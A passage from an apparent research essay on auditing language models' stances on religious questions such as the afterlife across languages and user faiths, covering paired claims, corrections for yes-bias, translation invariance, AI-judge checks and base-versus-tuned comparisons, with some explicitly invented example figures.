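| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 / 17 | 50 / 31 | 36 / 28 | 42 / 26 | 41 / 26 |
| Fanar | 35 / 23 | 35 / 31 | 42 / 28 | 35 / 29 | 37 / 28 |

All three models did worse in Arabic, the language of the encyclopedia, though GPT-4o's share of completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the answers that were no longer fully correct were marked partly correct, a category that could include correct answers with extra detail. GPT-4o also marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers less well in Arabic.

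Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because the web contains more Hanafi material. Another possible reason is that the reference answers for the other schools contain more mistakes, since the team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries. Newer models would probably score higher overall, but they could still serve a Maliki user worse than a Hanafi one.

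The researchers also tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure, using 48 of the questions in each language. They told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail if they didn't. Gemini declined 90% of the questions in Arabic but only 20% in English, where 40% of its responses were wrong. GPT-4o never declined in English. Under a sterner warning, Fanar declined 84% in Arabic and 4% in English, where it was wrong more than half the time. How often the models declined varied far more between languages than their accuracy did, so it depended heavily on the language and only loosely on how likely they were to be right.

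### What each view would count as a fault

A Moroccan woman might ask a model in French whether there is life after death and get a survey of views. If she asks in Arabic the next day, she might get the answer that God will raise the dead, even though she has not mentioned her religion either time.

A supporter of neutrality would object to any such shift, because the model took a side in one language that it declined to take in the other. The wording and examples could still differ, as long as the model doesn't favour one side more in one language than in the other. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model may reasonably mention different institutions in different languages, and an Arabic survey of views could explain barzakh more fully than a French one.

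Supporters of deference would worry more that answers change too little. If she had said in French that she was a Muslim, they would want the model to explain what Islam teaches, and they would consider another general survey a failure. If she then asked about the funeral prayer and said that she followed the Maliki school, a Hanbali answer would also be a failure. Supporters who want models to match a population might welcome the Arabic reply, but those who want models to respond only to what users disclose would call it a guess, even if it suited her.

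Supporters of honest uncertainty would object to a model whose credence changes with the language of the question. If the model puts the chance of an afterlife at 30% in French and 60% in Arabic, at least one of the figures is wrong, because the evidence has not changed. Different training text doesn't justify the difference, since the same model has read both the French and the Arabic arguments and should weigh them together. The model may reasonably be less confident in Arabic about a legal ruling that it recalls less reliably in that language. But poorer recall would justify only a less certain answer about the afterlife, not a more devout one.

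## How to audit these stances

An auditor could measure exactly how far the Moroccan woman's French and Arabic answers differ and still not know whether the model had failed. Supporters of neutrality, deference and honest uncertainty would judge the difference by different standards, so an audit has to begin by choosing one. A developer or an outside group could then proceed as follows:

1. State the aim, and write down which results would count as a failure.
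2. Choose the claims, and pair each one with its opposite.
3. Choose measures of what the model asserts, what it leaves out and how evenly it treats religions.
4. Choose the languages, users and versions of the model to compare.
5. Translate the questions and have native speakers review them.
6. Collect the answers, asking each question in a new conversation.
7. Check any AI judge against human raters.
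8. Correct for a general habit of saying yes or no, then compare the results.
9. Apply the standards written down at the start.

OpenAI tests its models against a written standard, the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe picked out 225 requirements in the Spec and wrote 596 prompts to test them, each with a note on what compliance would look like. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Even people who dislike the Spec can learn something from these figures, because they know what standard OpenAI applied.

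### Choosing the questions

The audit needs contested claims, such as "Death is the complete end of a person" and "There is a God". It also needs settled empirical claims as controls, such as "The Earth is more than a billion years old". A model should give every user the same answer to the controls in every language. If the answers differ, the translation may be faulty, or the model may be letting the user's faith override the evidence.

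Non-religious placebos are open questions with little connection to religion, such as whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in our galaxy. If post-training changes answers to these questions as much as it changes answers about death, the change is probably not specific to religion.

Each claim needs an opposite because many models lean toward one answer whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 tuned models. An anxious person tends to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Average agreement with the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.82 across people but +0.68 across models, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. The paper attributes 81 to 90% of the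 differences between models to such response biases, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. The biases were weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

A statement's opposite has to be exact. "A soul survives death" would be a poor opposite to "Death is the complete end of a person", because a Buddhist who expects rebirth without a permanent soul might reject both. "Something of a person continues after death" is better, and it avoids the word "not", which models sometimes mishandle.

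### Choosing the measures

To measure what a model asserts, an auditor should combine survey questions with open-ended ones, because the two can give unrelated results. Didenko and colleagues cite a test called STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with what they wrote about everyday situations. The typical correlation between the two within a model was only 0.04.

The auditor should also present the options in both orders. Didenko's team kept a fixed order in their test of secular and traditional choices. In 129 of the 141 items where they could identify the direction automatically, the more secular or less obedient option came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would have looked more secular and less obedient than it was. A small pilot had found no large order effects, but the team did not keep enough detail to rule out subtle ones.

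Asking each question in a new conversation keeps earlier questions from affecting later answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models drift by up to 1.2 standard deviations toward socially desirable answers as a questionnaire goes on.

To test for omission, the auditor could start with Wingate and colleagues' rule that any mention of religion counts, then separately check whether replies that recommend friends or therapists also mention clergy. To test for uneven treatment, the auditor could ask for advice about changing religion in both directions, as in the conversion test.

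### Translating the questions

Two translators should translate each question independently, then settle their differences. A third, who has not seen the original, translates the result back into English, and the auditor compares the two English versions. This method, called back-translation, catches most changes in literal meaning.

Translating a prompt back into English does not catch changes of tone. Arabic has a plain phrase for life after death, *al-hayat ba'd al-mawt*, and a Quranic term for the hereafter, *al-akhira*. A translator could turn both into "the afterlife", but a model may give a more devout answer to the Quranic term because that term appears mostly in religious writing in its training data.

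Native speakers should review each question, including some who hold the relevant faith and some who do not. A Muslim is more likely to notice that a question misstates what Muslims expect after death, and an atheist is more likely to notice that it assumes an afterlife. Didenko and colleagues describe a cultural test, CulturalBench, whose makers kept a question only if at least four of five reviewers agreed on it. An audit of religious stances could use the same threshold.

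Comparing word counts is a quick extra check on translations. The Russian versions of Didenko's items had on average 89% as many words as the English ones, but one had only 31% as many, which could mean that part of the scenario was missing.

### Whether a question means the same in each language

Even a good translation may be easier to agree with in one language than in another. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if people with the same belief answer it in the same way whatever group they belong to. *Position* (2025) gives a definition by Meredith:

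F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the answer, ξ is the belief the question should measure, g is the group (here, the language), and F is the distribution of answers. The equation requires that, among respondents whose belief has the same strength y, this distribution is the same in every language.

*AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave models psychological questionnaires in several languages, including one on what a person's self-worth depends on. The largest gap between Arabic and English was on questions about God's love, where the Arabic scores were higher by 20.2% of the maximum. The models may have become more devout in Arabic, or the Arabic questions may have been easier to agree with, but the scores alone can't show which.

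To check a translation, an auditor could recruit bilingual believers and unbelievers and give each person the questions in a randomly chosen language. If Muslims reject "Death is the complete end of a person" 95% of the time in English but only 75% of the time in Arabic, the translation needs revising. A question that fails with people is a poor choice for models too, though one that works with people may not work the same way for models.

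A weaker property, metric invariance, is enough for some comparisons. Suppose each answer depends on belief in this way:

answer = τ + λ × belief + noise

Suppose the average answer in each language is τ + λb, where b is the model's belief, τ is the language's starting level, and λ is how strongly belief affects the answer. Metric invariance requires only that λ is the same in every language. If belief changes from b₁ to b₂ during post-training, the average answer changes by (τ + λb₂) − (τ + λb₁) = λ(b₂ − b₁), so τ drops out. The auditor can compare how far post-training moved the model in Arabic and in English if τ stayed the same within each language. To say that the model is more religious in Arabic than in English, the auditor also needs τ to be the same in both.

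Human surveys often fail the strict test. Didenko and colleagues report that only one part of the World Values Survey's index of personal freedom is invariant across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, argues that strict invariance is too demanding, while other researchers have shown that ignoring failures distorts conclusions. An auditor can reasonably drop the questions that fail badly and report the test results for the rest.

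### Checking the AI judges

Open-ended answers, unlike yes-or-no ones, need a judge, and thousands of them are too many for people to read, so auditors need an AI to score them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or less-resourced settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge's scores with human scores or known correct labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where the check is least needed.

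*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, found that AI judges agreed with people as closely in languages with little training text as in other languages. The three judges also agreed with one another more than the three human annotators did (0.82 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). But judges trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence of accuracy. Deciding whether a reply respects a religion also takes more interpretation than deciding whether a sentence is grammatical.

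Israelsen and colleagues found one such problem of interpretation in replies that described a change of religion as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". People read this as strong encouragement to convert, because the user would gain new beliefs. GPT-5.4, the judge, tended to score it as discouragement, because the user would keep the old ones. If so, the judge's scores should have been lower than people's, but the team reports that they were higher. The six human raters also all came from the research group, so their near-perfect agreement (0.96) does not show that a Hindu or a Bahá'í would have read the replies the same way.

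An audit should use raters from several religious traditions and some with no religion, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The auditor should compare the judge with each group separately, because a judge can match the average rater and still agree with one group whenever the groups disagree. If agreement is around 90%, a random sample of 100 answers per language would estimate it to within about six percentage points.

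### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. An auditor chooses two contested claims, two settled controls and two placebos. With their opposites, these make 12 items. The languages are English, Arabic, Hindi, French, Indonesian and Chinese. In one condition the user mentions no religion, in another the user is a practising Muslim, and in the last the user is an atheist. The auditor tests the base and tuned versions of one model and collects 20 answers to every item in every condition:

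12 items × 6 languages × 3 users × 2 versions × 20 answers = 8,640 answers

This is only 20 answers for each of 432 combinations. Collecting more answers to the same items would not make the items more representative of religion. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models 225 questions 30 times each, and the repeated answers were almost identical. They calculate that treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have understated the margin of error by a factor of about 5.5. They also cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.03 would typically take about 1,000 items. With two contested claims, the auditor can draw conclusions about those claims but not about religion in general.

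### Correcting for a habit of saying yes

Suppose that, in English and with no religion mentioned, the base model agrees with "Death is the complete end of a person" in 6 of 20 answers (0.30) and the tuned model in 12 (0.60). Suppose also that agreement with the opposite statement rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Part of the 0.30 increase must then come from a greater tendency to agree with any statement, rather than from a shift toward materialism.

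The auditor can correct for this by subtracting agreement with the opposite from agreement with the claim:

| | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Agreement with its opposite | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Net stance | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

The net shift is 0.20, while raw agreement rose by 0.30. The raw figure overstates the change in stance by more than that gap suggests, because net stance runs from −1 to +1. If the whole rise of 0.30 had come from a change of stance, agreement with the opposite would have fallen by 0.30, and the net shift would have been 0.60.

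Meyer and colleagues estimate stance as half the difference between agreement with a claim and agreement with its opposite, and the habit of saying yes as half the sum. Here, agreement rose by 0.30 for the materialist claim and by 0.10 for its opposite, so stance accounts for (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10 of the 0.30 rise and the habit of saying yes for (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20. Only a third of the apparent move toward materialism is a change of stance. The method assumes that the habit affects both statements equally, which may not hold when agreement is already close to 0 or 1.

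Refusals should be counted separately. A model that refuses every question agrees with neither statement, so its net stance is zero, the same as that of a model that rejects both.

The net shift of 0.20 could also easily be noise, because with 20 answers behind each figure its standard error is about 0.22. The auditor could ask about this pair again, collecting 400 answers per combination. That would take 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 400 = 28,800 short answers and reduce the standard error to about 0.05. If the model is open, the auditor can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling.

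The larger run should use several wordings, in case the result depends on a particular wording. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded the Primals Inventory, the tuned models' average scores changed by only 0.15 points out of 5.

### Comparing the shift across languages

Auditors have to make the correction separately in each language, because the lean toward "no" that Braun found in English had no consistent counterpart in German or Polish. Current models have the problem too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

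Suppose the larger run confirms the English figures and gives these for Arabic and Hindi:

| Language | Claim, base to tuned | Opposite, base to tuned | Raw rise | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.70 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Hindi | 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Judged by the raw rise, post-training hardly affected the Arabic answers and affected the Hindi ones most. After correction, the Arabic shift is as large as the English one, and the Hindi shift is half that size. Even with 400 answers per figure, the difference of 0.10 between English and Hindi has a standard error of about 0.07, so it may be due to chance.

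The auditor should then compute the same net shift for the placebos. If the tuned model also shifted by 0.20 toward saying that intelligent life exists elsewhere, the change in its answers about death may have nothing to do with religion.

### Why base models need a different format

Software for a tuned model wraps each conversation in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models usually haven't learned what these markers mean, so researchers generally give them plain text instead. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used the template with a small base model from the Qwen family, the model produced gibberish. Some researchers also change the question. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) asked tuned models a direct question and gave base models a statement to complete.

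An auditor might ask the tuned model "Is there life after death?" and have the base model complete "After death, a person…". The answers may then differ even if post-training didn't change the model's stance, because the second prompt already suggests that something follows death.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of tuning from those of the template. Maczan asked eight small base models and their tuned versions about themselves, and tested each tuned version with and without its template. The table shows how often the answers included disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI", and claims of experience, such as "I feel".

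| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Of the 41-point rise in disclaimers, 24 points appeared with the format held constant and 17 came from adding the template. The tuned models made claims of experience more often than the base models in plain text, but less often with the template.

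Post-training taught the model to respond to the template, and ordinary users always get it, so the template effect is not simply an error. An auditor should therefore report all three conditions, which in the invented example adds 4,320 answers and brings the total to 12,960.

Showing the base model a few sample questions and answers helps only partly. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples made a Gemma base model much more accurate, yet it still followed the expected layout at most 22% of the time. For an audit of stances, the samples should be unrelated to religion and include as many "no" answers as "yes" answers, or they may influence the results.

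The auditor also has to count unusable replies separately. In a safety test by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, 30% of the base model's replies that the AI judge called safe were incoherent, such as answering a request with "How can I help you?", and the team did not count these as safe. If a judge scored similar replies to a question about the afterlife as "takes no side", the base model would look neutral even though it had not answered the question.

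### What outsiders can and cannot detect

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a way for outsiders to detect when a company may have steered its chatbot toward an ideology. They adapted a method that Levin and colleagues had designed to detect copied system prompts. It works as follows:

1. Ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions many times and save the answers.
2. Repeat this later.
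3. Use another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each batch.
4. Measure how similar the two averages are.
5. For each question, shuffle the answers randomly between the batches and measure the similarity again. Do this many times.
6. Calculate p, the share of shuffles in which the batches are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If p is below 0.05, report a change.

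One test of the method on religion added instructions such as "You are a Christian who believes in the divinity of Jesus" to a neutral system prompt. The test used 100 pairs of prompts covering 20 worldviews, from Catholic to atheist. With GPT-4o, the method detected 73 of 77 changes and raised one false alarm in the 23 pairs without a change. With Claude Sonnet 4, it detected 76 of 77 changes. It also worked on a long system prompt from Grok 4 that had been rewritten to favour conservative Christian values.

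The five questions covered matters such as politicians who quote scripture and the role of religion in schools, but not whether God exists or what happens after death. The method detects only that answers have changed. It could flag an update that made a chatbot more even-handed as well as one that made it preach, and even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger it. It would not flag a chatbot that had been biased from the start as long as its answers stayed the same. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, not retraining. The method is best used as a cheap monitor for deciding when to run the full audit again.

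Outsiders can do most of the full audit on any public chatbot, including comparing languages and users, checking the controls and looking for omissions. But developers of the leading closed models do not release base versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tilt in those models came from pre-training or post-training. A developer could settle this by comparing the base and released models itself and publishing their answers, or by giving an outside group temporary access to the base model and to copies saved during post-training. Until then, outsiders have to study causes in open models, which may have been trained quite differently.

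### The same results under three aims

Suppose the invented audit also finds that the tuned model largely agrees with whatever the user believes. The table applies each aim to the tuned model's net stance on "Death is the complete end of a person", where a positive score means agreement. The results are valid only if the questions work the same way in both languages, which we assume here. The last row describes a second invented model.

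| Result | Neutrality | Deference | Honest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no religion mentioned: +0.05 | Pass | Pass, if the model asks about the user's faith when it matters | Undecided without a stated probability and reasons |
| Arabic, no religion mentioned: −0.30 | Fail | Fail, if the model guessed the user's faith from the language | Fail, because the evidence is the same as in English |
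| English, Muslim user: −0.80 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| English, atheist user: +0.60 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Second model, every language and user: +0.40 | Fail | Fail | Pass, if it gives its confidence and sound reasons |

In the deference column, deference means answering within a faith that the user has disclosed. Someone who wants models to match a population would instead compare the Arabic score with a survey of Arabic speakers, and might object only that −0.30 is too weak.

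Yes-or-no questions are not enough to test whether a model is honest about its uncertainty. A model that assigns a 60% probability to death being the end might agree with that claim every time, which would give it a net stance of +1 and make it look certain. The auditor has to ask for the probability directly and check that it stays the same across languages and users.

An auditor who chose the aim after seeing these figures could pass or fail either model at will. To prevent this, the auditor should publish the aim and the pass marks before collecting any answers. If the aim is neutrality, the pass mark might be a net stance within 0.10 of zero in every language and for every user. Publishing the full set of answers afterwards would let people who prefer a different aim regrade the model by their own standard.
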